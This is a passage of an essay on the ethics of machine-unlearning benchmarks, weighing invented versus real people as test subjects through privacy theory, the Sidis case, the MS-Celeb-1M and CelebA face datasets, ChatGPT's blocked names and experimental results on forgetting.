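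A synthetic face depicts no real person, but it can still raise privacy concerns for the people whose photographs trained the generator. Their grounds for objecting depend on who they were and what they had agreed to. If they never agreed, the benchmark has shifted the consent problem from the people it would have named to unnamed people in the generator's training data.

Replacing real people with invented ones is still an improvement. A benchmark that includes a celebrity gives their name, a labelled photograph and a list of questions about their life, whereas a photograph used to train a face generator is one of a great many that shape its output. Unless the generator reproduces someone's face almost exactly, nobody can learn anything about that person from the faces it produces. The stronger claim that invented people involve no real person at all is more accurate for text benchmarks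 such as TOFU and FAME, but even there, the language model that wrote the biographies was trained on writing about real people.

### Real people as controls

Most of these teams still test their models on real people. Maini and colleagues combine nine scores into one measure of how useful a model remains, and three of the nine come from questions about real authors. Dontsov and colleagues test whether models recognize 150 celebrities who have appeared on the Forbes Celebrity 100 list. Ma and colleagues use a general test of multimodal models that includes a celebrity task. Xu and colleagues test PEBench models on famous singers, and their opening illustration of unlearning shows the model mistaking a picture of Joe Biden for someone else.

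An update that removes fine-tuned knowledge about invented people might also damage pre-trained knowledge about real ones, and testing only on invented people would miss that damage. Maini and colleagues saw it when they used gradient difference to remove knowledge of ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B. The model's answers about real authors got worse, but less than its answers about the invented authors it was supposed to retain. Its answers about general world facts barely changed. They also warn that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

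MLLMU-Bench can be used to measure the damage to a model's knowledge of real people. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 invented people, then applied gradient ascent to 5%, 10% or 15% of them. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about 153 real celebrities, who served as controls. The table gives the model's accuracy on these questions before and after each update, with the change in percentage points.

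| Share of invented people to forget | Targets | Invented people to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.70% → 44.40% (−7.30) | 46.11% → 39.09% (−7.02) | 51.80% → 45.56% (−6.24) |
| 10% | 49.15% → 43.85% (−5.30) | 46.68% → 41.91% (−4.77) | 51.80% → 42.64% (−9.16) |
| 15% | 51.87% → 40.93% (−10.94) | 48.06% → 40.43% (−7.63) | 51.80% → 40.36% (−11.44) |

At 5%, the targets lost 7.30 points and the celebrities, whom the model was not supposed to forget, lost 6.24, about 85% as much. In the two larger tests, the celebrities lost more than the targets. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the celebrities fared worse even at 5%. Accuracy about the targets fell by a third, from 25.81% to 17.19%, while accuracy about the celebrities fell by half, from 17.35% to 8.66%. By these measures, the method hardly distinguished between the two groups.

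Gradient ascent is a crude method, and other methods did less damage. Negative preference optimization, a modified form of gradient ascent, lowered the celebrities' scores by 2.29 points at 5% and the targets' by 6.09. Instructing the model not to reveal private information lowered the celebrities' scores by only 0.20 points and the targets' by 4.90, but it leaves the knowledge in the model. Harm to the celebrity controls is therefore not inevitable, though in these tests the methods that harmed them less also tended to produce less forgetting.

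No celebrity is in the forget set or the retain set, but the update still changes the model's answers about celebrities. The researchers don't want the model to forget the people used as controls, yet every failed method makes the model more likely to get their birthplaces or occupations wrong.

In a laboratory this does the celebrities little harm, because the researchers score the wrong answers and nobody relies on them. The same side effect would be more serious in a chatbot with millions of users, since one person's erasure request could degrade what users learn about someone else. Developers can use real people as controls to detect this problem before they release a model. Researchers therefore have a better justification for using real people as controls than as targets, because the test is meant to detect damage that could affect people like the controls.

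The table suggests that a team testing only on invented people could have underestimated the damage to pre-trained knowledge. When the model had to forget 10% of the invented people, its score on those it should have remembered fell by 4.77 points, barely half the drop for celebrities. At 15%, the gap between the two drops was nearly four points. On a second model, Idefics2-8B, the score for celebrities also fell further than the score for retained invented people in both tests, but only about a point further. The 5% row is less reliable because the paper gives exactly the same figures for retained people on both models, which looks like a copying error.

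Some newer benchmarks include no real people. Savelli and colleagues check for side effects with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and Sun and colleagues check for them using the invented people the model was not meant to forget. Both choices satisfy the ethical argument, but neither directly tests whether the model still answers correctly about real people. Using people who died long ago as controls could test this while addressing most of the ethical concern. Models learned about Abraham Lincoln and Charles Dickens in pre-training, just as they learned about film stars, and photographs of both men exist.

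## The view that fame does not cancel privacy

According to the third view, fame reduces the privacy a person can expect, but a famous person still has a claim over what strangers do with the details of her life, including details that anyone can look up. Using Charles Dickens as a control instead of a living film star makes sense only if the film star has something to lose by being included, and on this view she does.

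Anyone who holds this view has to explain how reusing a fact that isn't secret can wrong someone. The best-known explanations come from Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, and Daniel Solove, a law professor, who developed them long before anyone built an unlearning benchmark.

### Information and the setting it came from

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular social settings. Norms of appropriateness determine which information belongs in a setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share one's physical condition but not one's salary. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum uses the term "contextual integrity" to mean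 that both kinds of norm are respected.

Neither sort of norm depends on secrecy. Nissenbaum developed the theory to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, which records things that any passer-by could have seen. She holds that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", so these norms apply in public places too. In a short text for the festival Ars Electronica, she also lists the roles of the people involved and the principles of transmission, the conditions under which information passes between people, such as in confidence or for payment.

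Suppose Mara Velling, the invented film actor, tells a magazine about her treatment for bowel cancer because she wants readers to get tested. An editor adds this to her Wikipedia article. Without asking her, a benchmark team then uses a language model to turn the article into questions, including one about what illness she had. The fact was already public, but it now has a different audience and a different use. Velling was speaking to people who might need the same test, whereas the researchers need only a short answer to compare with a model's output.

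It is harder to say whether the team has broken a norm. A magazine interview is hardly confidential, and Velling knew that readers would repeat what she said. The team has done nothing wrong if benchmarks follow the norms of journalism and reference works, but it may have broken one if they follow the norms of medical research, where investigators usually need permission to use a person's health information. Benchmarks are too new to have settled norms, so people can accept Nissenbaum's theory and still disagree about this case. That flexibility may help explain why the theory has so few opponents. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, itself a critique, reports that scientists who discuss the theory understand it to varying degrees but do not dissent from it.

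Under Nissenbaum's approach, whoever changes an established flow of information must justify the change. The team would have to explain why it needs to ask about Velling's illness rather than about her films or an invented patient's illness.

The complaint also depends on how the researchers use the question. If they put it in the forget set, they are trying to stop the model from naming her illness. She might welcome that, and she can object only to the published file that repeats the information. If they put it in the retain set, they count it as a success when the model keeps naming her illness, and it is hard to see how that benefits her.

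### When harmless facts add up

Contextual integrity applies equally to the movement of one fact or a thousand, but Solove's idea of aggregation explains why the number matters. His *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005) sorts the activities that cause privacy problems instead of seeking a single definition of privacy. One of these activities is aggregation, the gathering of information about a person. One detail reveals little, but many details combined can reveal things that the person did not expect anyone to know.

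Suppose one newspaper reports that Velling owns a bakery with her brother, another that she bakes there before filming, and a third that filming starts at nine on weekdays. None of these facts is sensitive on its own, but someone who has all three knows where to find her early on a weekday morning. Some biographical details can also help a fraudster, because companies have long verified customers' identities by asking for a mother's maiden name or an elementary school. RWKU has questions about both.

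María Angel and Ryan Calo, two legal scholars, have criticised Solove's approach for offering no clear way to tell privacy problems from other problems. Solove (2026) replies that privacy is many different things related by family resemblance. The dispute matters in law because courts have to decide what a privacy statute covers. It matters less for Velling, who objects to a stranger knowing where she is before nine, whatever anyone calls the problem.

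Wikipedia has usually done the aggregating already, as defenders of RWKU point out, and this is a more practical difficulty for the third view. Aggregation is a serious objection only when a project joins things that used to be separate, such as a name, photographs and facts from several databases. Researchers do this more often when they test multimodal models than when they test text models, because they have to match faces to biographies.

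### Famous for what, and for how long

The third view needs an account of how much privacy a famous person loses, since without some loss nobody could report on a president without permission. The classic account is *The Right to Privacy* (1890). Alarmed by newspapers that traded in gossip, Warren and Brandeis argued that the law should protect people from the publication of true facts about their private lives. They accepted that public office narrows this protection. In their example, it would be wrong to publish that a modest and retiring man has a speech impediment or cannot spell, but acceptable to comment on the same traits in a would-be congressman.

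Warren and Brandeis would protect facts about a person's private life that have "no legitimate connection with his fitness for a public office". They also thought everyone may keep some things from popular curiosity, whether in public life or not. Shah and colleagues drew a similar line when they limited their questions about senators to the political record. The standard is less clear for people who hold no office. A novelist's books and prizes are plainly part of her public role and her elementary school is not, but her marriage might be if she wrote a novel about it.

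How a person became famous also matters. The survivor of a plane crash has not accepted public attention in exchange for a career, as an actor has. Fame can fade too, and a person who was once in every newspaper may have lived quietly for decades since.

The best-known American case on faded fame is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940). William James Sidis lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16. He came to hate the attention. By 20 he was a recluse, according to the Legal History Blog (2015), and at 39 he operated an adding machine and lived alone in a Boston rooming house. *The New Yorker* profiled him in August 1937 in a series called "Where Are They Now?" The profile described his untidy room, his curious laugh, his collection of streetcar transfers and his efforts to hide who he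 was.

Sidis sued for invasion of privacy and did not claim in that part of the case that anything in the article was false. The judges called the article merciless and a "ruthless exposure of a once public character", and they conceded that it invaded his privacy by the strict standards of Warren and Brandeis, but they ruled against him. They held that the public could still take an interest in whether the prodigy had fulfilled his early promise, and that it would be unwise to stop newspapers, books and magazines from discussing the misfortunes of public figures when everyone else does. It didn't matter whether Sidis had wanted to be famous, because the court allowed limited scrutiny of anyone who had achieved the status of a public figure or had it "thrust upon him".

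*Sidis* is therefore a legal defeat for the third view. The journalist Anthony Lewis thought the decision was mistaken, according to a 2008 review on the website Sidis Archives. The review summarizes the ruling as meaning that a person who was once famous is always famous, but the court did not go that far. The judges tied their decision to a particular question about Sidis's life that the article answered, and they left room for a different result where revelations are so intimate and unwarranted "as to outrage the community's notions of decency".

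The court's reasoning also does not apply well to benchmarks. A magazine reader in 1937 might have wondered what became of the boy who lectured at Harvard. A benchmark question about what Sidis collected would not serve that curiosity, because the researchers would care only whether the model could answer it. The court's main reason for overriding his privacy would therefore not apply, though a court today might find other reasons.

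### MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft's 2016 face dataset MS-Celeb-1M shows what can happen when researchers treat people as either famous or not. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out to build software that could recognise a million celebrities. They started with Freebase, a public database of people and things, and kept real people who "have/had public attentions". This included people who, like Sidis, were no longer in the public eye. They then ranked everyone by how often they were mentioned on the web and took the top million.

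They used celebrities because recognising them, as opposed to a private group of people, "represents public interest", and because the pictures were easy to share. They pointed out that a security department may have many labelled faces of its own but cannot publish them. Unlearning researchers also choose famous people partly for convenience.

A list of a million people has to go far beyond household names. For the part of the dataset used to score software, the team adjusted the sampling to include more "tail celebrities", people whom the web rarely mentions, so that other researchers would work on the hard cases. This is a sensible way to test recognition, but it makes the public file more likely to include the faces of some of the people who have the best claim to be left alone.

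Microsoft released about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, and the full list of a million names. Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher in Berlin, looked up who the people in the images were. Harvey acknowledges in *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) that most were American and British actors. But a search of their Wikipedia descriptions for "journalist" found 798 people, with 69,219 images among them. The release also included 101 images of the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif and 107 of the security expert Bruce Schneier.

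The *Financial Times* reported that nobody had asked these people for consent, and that those it contacted had not known they were included (Murgia, 2019, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*). One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, said, "I am in no sense a public person". Many readers would disagree, since he publishes under his own name. Both views make sense if being public is a matter of degree and of subject. A writer is public for what he writes, but his readers do not need software that can pick him out of a crowd.

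Murgia also names the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the former consumer-protection official Julie Brill as people in the dataset. Harvey's list shows no images for any of these four, so Microsoft distributed only their names. That is a smaller intrusion but not a trivial one, because the names served as a list of people whose pictures other researchers should collect. Researchers at a laboratory run jointly with the Chinese company SenseTime, for example, used the names as search terms and gathered about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

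MS-Celeb-1M is a much clearer case of aggregation than a set of trivia questions. Every photograph was already on the web, and a stranger learns little from one photograph of Schneier, but a hundred filed under his name can train a system to recognise him in unlabelled pictures. Combining images can also reveal a fact directly. Guo and colleagues list large changes in a celebrity's appearance, including those caused by sex reassignment surgery, among the technical challenges that made the task attractive. Filing photographs from before and after such surgery under one name could disclose a person's medical history to someone who had seen only the recent ones.

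### What remained after the withdrawal

Microsoft took the dataset's website down in April 2019, after the *Financial Times* first reported on how companies were using it. The company explained to the newspaper that the employee who ran the site had left and that "the research challenge is over". In those explanations, it did not tell researchers to stop using the data or mention the people in it.

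By then there were many copies. Harvey found the files on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, where users in at least nine countries were distributing them by 10 June 2019. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a competition that year. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) noted the withdrawal but used the cleaned version anyway, because it aimed to inform the debate about how researchers collect faces and needed a realistic system to study. So complete deletion would also have had a drawback, because outsiders could no longer have examined what the data had been used to build.

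Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how well the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M had worked. They collected about 1,400 papers that cited the dataset or its derivatives, meaning datasets and models made from it, and read a fifth of them. In this sample they found 54 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal. If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 270 such uses, and the true number is probably higher because the team could not find every derivative.

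Peng and colleagues also found five derived datasets that still offered the original images, and 20 code repositories that still offered models trained on them. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research. Of the 21 repositories with such models that they examined, only three passed on that restriction, and the other 18 permitted commercial use. Someone who downloaded a model from one of those 18 would have had no obvious sign that its training data came with conditions or that Microsoft had withdrawn the data. Peng and colleagues blame this partly on Microsoft ending the project without clearly telling users to stop using the data.

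*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M. The search used the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed projects that use derivatives such as MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, as many researchers do.

Research from 2026 suggests that the derived datasets matter more than the original. *FunFace* (2026), which presents a new way to train face recognition, used both MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. In the ethics statement, the team acknowledges the withdrawal, explains that it needed the data for a fair comparison with earlier work, and encourages others to use alternatives where possible. The explanation is honest and shows why the practice is hard to stop. As long as earlier results come from the withdrawn data, each new team has a reason to use it, and its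 results give the next team the same reason.

Other researchers are still improving the collection. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained models on MS1MV3, which has 5,179,510 images under 93,431 identities. The paper does not mention that Microsoft withdrew the original. Among other defects, the researchers looked for people whose photographs were split across two or more folders. They found 1,887 groups of folders that each showed the same person, and merged each group under a single label. The models then needed about 22% fewer training steps to match the earlier accuracy. The merging corrects errors for the researchers, but for the people in the photographs it also completes the aggregation that Microsoft began.

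Even if every copy of MS1MV3 were deleted, most of the people in it would remain in other face datasets. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked how many of MS1MV3's 93,431 identities also appear in WebFace42M, a larger collection, and flagged 82,780 (89%).

Treating RWKU as another MS-Celeb-1M would be unfair. Surveillance companies used Microsoft's images to develop systems that identify people, while RWKU has no photographs and tests whether facts that remain on Wikipedia can be removed from a model. But both datasets are hard to withdraw once released. Because RWKU's licence is open, the team could remove someone from its own version but not from the copies on other researchers' computers. Researchers who accept that famous people have some claim to privacy therefore need to consider that claim before they publish.

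### CelebA, which nobody withdrew

CelebA is older than MS-Celeb-1M and still officially available. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per image for attributes such as smiling, wearing glasses and looking young. The Multimedia Laboratory (MMLAB) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which made the dataset, gives its terms on the page *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Users may use the data only for non-commercial research and may not share it outside their organisation. The laboratory says that the images come from the internet and are not its property, and that it is not responsible for their content.

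These terms protect the laboratory and, to some extent, the owners of the pictures. They do not mention the consent of the people shown or offer them a way to opt out. Those people do benefit from one condition, which is that the laboratory releases the file linking images to identities only on request. An ordinary user therefore gets faces without knowing which belong to the same person. Later work can undo this separation, as MLLMU-Bench did by pairing questions about its celebrity controls with their CelebA photographs. The ban on redistribution is also weak in practice, since even a university page, UCF's *CelebA*, directs readers to a copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

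Unlearning experiments on CelebA vary widely in how much they involve the people pictured. In one experiment in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), the forget set is pictures of women who are not smiling, not labelled young and not wearing glasses. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the labels for age and sex to test whether forgetting one group makes a model less fair to another. In both, a celebrity's photograph is one example of a category, and the person's name is irrelevant. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) instead splits the dataset by person, to make a search system stop finding particular people. *LEGATO* (2026) uses CelebA-HQ, a dataset derived from CelebA, to make an image generator forget individual faces.

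The objection from contextual integrity is stronger for the experiments on individuals, because they single people out. But those are also the experiments that could lead to a tool for removing someone from a face-search system, which the people in MS-Celeb-1M might have wanted. Researchers could do both kinds of experiment with the faces of people who had agreed to take part, but they would have to recruit those people first.

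### Would this view forbid biography?

A biographer does nearly everything that Nissenbaum and Solove warn about. She takes facts from letters and interviews and puts them in a book that the letter writers and interviewees never imagined. She assembles small details into a portrait of her subject, who would often prefer that she didn't. If this wrongs the subject, then many biographies wrong their subjects, and powerful people could use privacy to escape scrutiny.

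People who hold the third view can reply that the purpose of a use matters, along with how the facts were selected and how sensitive they are. If Stephen King asked to be left out of a benchmark, the researchers could replace him with another famous person the model knows about, and the benchmark would barely change. A biographer of King could not honor the same request without abandoning the book.

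Biographers also select facts differently from unlearning researchers. A biographer includes an illness because it explains something, such as why a novelist stopped writing for three years, and reviewers can criticise her if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues kept a question if LLaMA3 could answer it. That is a good reason to use the question in a test, but it has no bearing on whether the fact deserves repeating. A biographer also needs a better reason to discuss a marriage or a diagnosis than to list someone's books, and European courts make similar distinctions in disputes over photographs of celebrities. Some unlearning researchers recognise this difference too. Guang and colleagues, for example, mark certain facts in PPU-Bench as sensitive.

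The reply keeps most biography acceptable, but it weakens the third view in two ways. First, considering purpose can favour the researchers. The profile of Sidis entertained magazine readers, while a benchmark may help to protect people who have never been famous, and many would think that the better purpose. Second, the view can no longer rule out every test on real people. Questions about a senator's votes or a novelist's prizes raise no problem of selection or sensitivity, and when the questions are this mild, it is a weak complaint that the researchers could have chosen someone else.

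The complaint is much stronger when the facts concern health or family, or when the person's fame was accidental or ended long ago. Researchers can usually fix the problem easily in those cases. A team with as many probes per person as RWKU could drop the one about Velling's cancer and still have about 65 left.

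## The view that the public has a claim to facts about the famous

Voters use facts about people in power to decide who should keep that power. The fourth view holds that the public therefore has its own claim to such facts, and that making a model forget them can be wrong even when the person they concern is glad of it. By contrast, the public loses nothing if researchers leave Mara Velling's cancer out of a benchmark.

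Suppose a transport minister resigns after giving a road contract to her husband's company, then runs for parliament ten years later. A voter asks a chatbot about her. If the developer has made the model forget the contract, the voter reads about a long career in transport policy and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. An unlearning method such as gradient ascent works the same way whether the forget set contains a private person's phone number or answers describing an abuse of office.

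### How far voters rely on chatbots

The argument depends on people asking AI models about politicians, and some do. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who used AI to research their ballots and choose candidates before the midterm elections. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong, so voters may be misinformed even when no one has removed information from the model.

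International figures suggest that using chatbots for news is still uncommon but growing. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 17% of the youngest group did. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, so most people who might look up Karsten would still come across her record somewhere else.

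People who rely on a chatbot's answer might not discover what the model left out. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of that gap exists because only 9% used chatbots for news. Even so, the rounded figures suggest that only a little under half of those users say they always or often follow the links. The rest would have little chance of noticing an omission.

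### Unlearning compared with delisting

People in Europe can already ask Google to remove links about them from its search results, so unlearning may look like an extension of an accepted practice. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They cite a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that required Google to hide certain links in the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

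Delisting and unlearning both leave the newspaper article about Karsten's contract on the web, but delisting leaves a reader more ways to find it. The judgment concerned searches for a person's name, so someone who searches for the road contract instead can still reach the article. A good unlearning method also keeps the model from revealing the fact through such indirect questions, and RWKU's adversarial probes test for this. The judgment also applied only to the EU versions of Google, whereas a changed model gives the same answers everywhere unless the developer keeps separate versions.

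Unlearning is also harder to notice, partly because researchers want it to be. Many of them treat signs of the change as flaws, as Savelli and colleagues did when a model responded to questions about Monica Hughes with statements of ignorance instead of guesses. By the same standard, a perfect removal of Karsten's contract might leave a confident and false account of why she resigned. Hiding the change makes sense for a phone number, because a stranger who sees a gap learns that there is something to look for, but voters asking about a minister need to learn that.

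### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, doubt that unlearning can do what either side expects. Like Ren and colleagues, they distinguish removal from suppression, and they also count a filter placed around an unchanged model as suppression. Most unlearning methods for generative AI are designed for suppression.

They use this distinction to derive five mismatches between the goals of unlearning and its methods. First, suppression is no substitute for removal, because the information may stay in the parameters. Second, removal is no substitute for suppression, because a model trained without certain data can still produce something like it. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because he appeared in people's personal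 photographs. Third, changing a model does not guarantee what it will output, since a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. Fourth, no change to a model controls what people do with its outputs. Fifth, both removal and suppression can take out material that nobody meant to target.

Some of these limits would hinder a politician who wanted to clean up her reputation. A voter could still paste an old newspaper article into the chatbot and ask about Karsten's contract. Removing the article from the training data might not be enough if a parliamentary report described the same events. *SoK*, by Ren and colleagues, discusses findings that many techniques meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

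Removing too much is a bigger worry for the public. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photographs, or those where the person is only in the background. Documents about a politician raise the same difficulty because they are also about public business and other people. A developer who removed every document about Karsten's contract would also remove the record of the civil servant who objected to it and the journalist who exposed it.

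In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad accept most of the technical criticism of unlearning but argue that it can serve as a partial remedy alongside others, such as collecting less data. They want the remedy to be proportionate to the harm or the unlawful use of data, which would rule out removing everything about a person from a model because one address was wrongly published. In Karsten's case, a developer would also have to weigh what voters would lose.

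### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up, and they soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT returned a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the session. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models. This suggests a filter around the chatbot, which Bogen and colleagues would class as suppression rather than unlearning.

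Hood's case matters most for the accountability argument, because he was an elected mayor in Australia. ChatGPT had falsely named him among those found guilty of bribery at a company linked to the country's central bank. His lawyers said he had alerted the authorities and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. The first block on a name may date from then, according to Ars Technica. The block stopped the false story, but it also prevented his constituents from using ChatGPT to learn anything about him, including that he had exposed the bribery.

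The others' histories vary. Turley, a law professor and Fox News contributor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, but he told 404 Media that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the right to be forgotten to delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on that right, had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. Nobody seemed to know why Faber, a CNBC news anchor, was on the list.

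Ars Technica attributes the blocks to complaints about false statements, while Techdirt calls this speculation. The complaints explain Hood's block well, but they can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT still responded to the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Of the six people, only Scorza appears to have sought erasure.

OpenAI gave little explanation. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and confirmed that it had fixed the error. Ars Technica found the name working again by 3 December.

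OpenAI never said which David Mayer the tool had flagged. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted the professor's travel, finances and correspondence for years, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* The company would not say whether this was related to the block. The block affected every David Mayer, whoever it was meant for. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil of that name.

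The blocks also affected more than questions about the people themselves. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT failed even when his name was the answer to a question. Ars Technica expected the filter to stop the chatbot from discussing web pages that contained a blocked name, so someone could add the name to a page to trigger the block. If a developer blocked a politician's name in this way, the chatbot could fail to discuss articles about a scandal and everyone else involved in it.

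The latest evidence on how long the other blocks lasted is from April 2025. That month, ChatGPT still gave MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, no answer about Turley, but wrote at length about Nina Jankowicz, who had led the Biden administration's short-lived disinformation board. The group presented the contrast as evidence of bias. Turley had rejected the idea of a corporate conspiracy, but when a company doesn't explain its blocks, users can't easily tell a legal precaution from a political choice.

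Turley, the professor whose name ChatGPT blocked, asks in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) whether people have a "positive right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, and concedes that American law offers no established precedent for it. Such a right would belong to the person named, who could presumably give it up. The public's claim is separate, because Hood's constituents would have lost just as much information about him even if he had asked OpenAI to block his name.

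Users would at least have seen an error message. If OpenAI had instead changed the model to give a bland account of Hood's career with no mention of bribery, users might have taken much longer to notice.

### What a benchmark deletes

Researchers can rightly say that a single unlearning experiment censors nobody. When Jin and colleagues made LLaMA3 forget a famous person, they changed only their own copy of the model, so no member of the public lost access to a fact. This defence is less convincing for the research programme as a whole, because researchers publish methods in the hope that companies will use them. They can't count a method's future privacy benefits in its favour and then dismiss its future harms on the grounds that it is only research.

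How much unlearning research would help a censor depends on the kind of model. A company that runs its own chatbot can hide a politician with a list of names, as OpenAI's filter showed. Bogen and colleagues point out that models anyone can download cannot enforce such filters on their own, so a government that wanted one to omit a dissident would have to change the model itself. RWKU gives an unlearning method only the person's name to work from. There is a good privacy reason for this design, but it would be equally convenient for that government. The public would have some protection, because anyone who had kept the earlier version of the model could compare the two.

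### Forgetting Stephen King

RWKU simulates a request to remove all information about a person, such as Stephen King, from a model. King seems unlikely to make that request. He might want a model to stop giving out his home address or repeating a false story, but he would gain little from a model that could not identify him as a novelist. Readers would lose a source of facts about him, and the model might credit his books to someone else.

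A famous person's complaint may concern a single false fact. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date of birth for him. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him that this was impossible. His organisation, noyb, filed a complaint, which was still pending in late 2025 (noyb, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). Blocking his name would have been a poor substitute for fixing that one error.

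Defenders of unlearning can therefore argue that a model can forget one sensitive fact about a person and keep the rest. If a model forgot Karsten's home address and the name of her child's school, voters could still judge her as a minister. A request to forget her entirely should fail, and European law bases some of its exceptions to erasure on the public interest.

But removing a single fact can still do harm. If Karsten wanted to clean up her reputation, she would have only the contract removed and keep the rest of her career, because voters would find that biography plausible but would be suspicious of a model with no information about a former minister. Whether the removal is morally acceptable depends on whether the missing fact bears on her public role, as in Warren and Brandeis's test for politicians. By that test, a developer could agree to remove a hundred facts about her family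 and still refuse to remove one about the contract.

RWKU's score gives a method the same kind of credit for erasing a novelist's elementary school as for erasing his books, so researchers who try to improve the score are working towards a kind of removal that few famous people would want and that developers should usually refuse. The score is still useful as a stress test, because a method that leaves most of a person's biography intact may also fail on the one fact that person wants removed. But it can't show whether the method would remove an address and keep the books. FAME allows tests of partial removal on invented actors and directors. In a version about King, researchers could put his address in the forget set and his books in the retain set. They would have to invent the address, since publishing the real one would cause the harm that the method is supposed to prevent.

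## Do results on invented people hold for real ones?

If a method that removes an invented author from a model would remove Stephen King equally well, researchers have little reason to use King, and even a mild objection from him would make the invented author the better choice. But if the results differ, testing only on invented people could harm real ones. A company might adopt a method that worked on invented authors and then fail to remove a real person's address when she asks. Preventing such failures would be a better reason to use real people than convenience, though it would not automatically justify using anyone's biography.

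Results on celebrities and invented people are hard to compare because the two groups usually differ both in whether they exist and in whether models learned about them in pre-training or fine-tuning. If a method works on invented people and fails on celebrities, either difference could be the cause.

### Matched sets of real and invented things

Chew and colleagues make the most direct comparison with their benchmark, GEMMU. They suspected that earlier tests made unlearning look too easy. Many unlearning methods work like fine-tuning in reverse, so they might undo recent fine-tuning well but be much worse at removing what a model learned before fine-tuning.

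To find out, the team paired a set of real people with a set of 40 invented ones from CLEAR, and a set of real landmarks with a set of 40 invented ones, such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the invented sets, since the models already knew the real ones. They then applied negative preference optimization to each set with identical settings. After each epoch, or full pass through the training examples, they measured how much of its original score each model kept on image questions about the targets.

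Both models lost their knowledge of the invented people and landmarks within about one epoch, but their knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

This is good evidence of a difference, but the choice of method probably exaggerates it. Negative preference optimization ranked last of nine methods in the team's main ranking on both models. Even with settings tuned for it, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about real targets only from 74.9% to 72.1%. When the team averaged over eight methods, leaving out one that deletes neurons instead of training the model, knowledge of real targets still faded more slowly than knowledge of invented ones, but the gap was smaller. The team attributes the smaller gap to methods that cause almost no forgetting and methods that make the model collapse. Either kind would affect the real and invented sets about equally.

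Identical settings can also mislead. In another of the team's experiments, RMU clearly beat a method called KL minimization at a small learning rate, or step size, but lost by a wide margin when the rate was five times larger. Perhaps a rate that suits an invented author is too low for a president. For the main ranking, however, the team tuned each method on the real sets and reused those settings for the invented ones. That should have helped the methods forget real things, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

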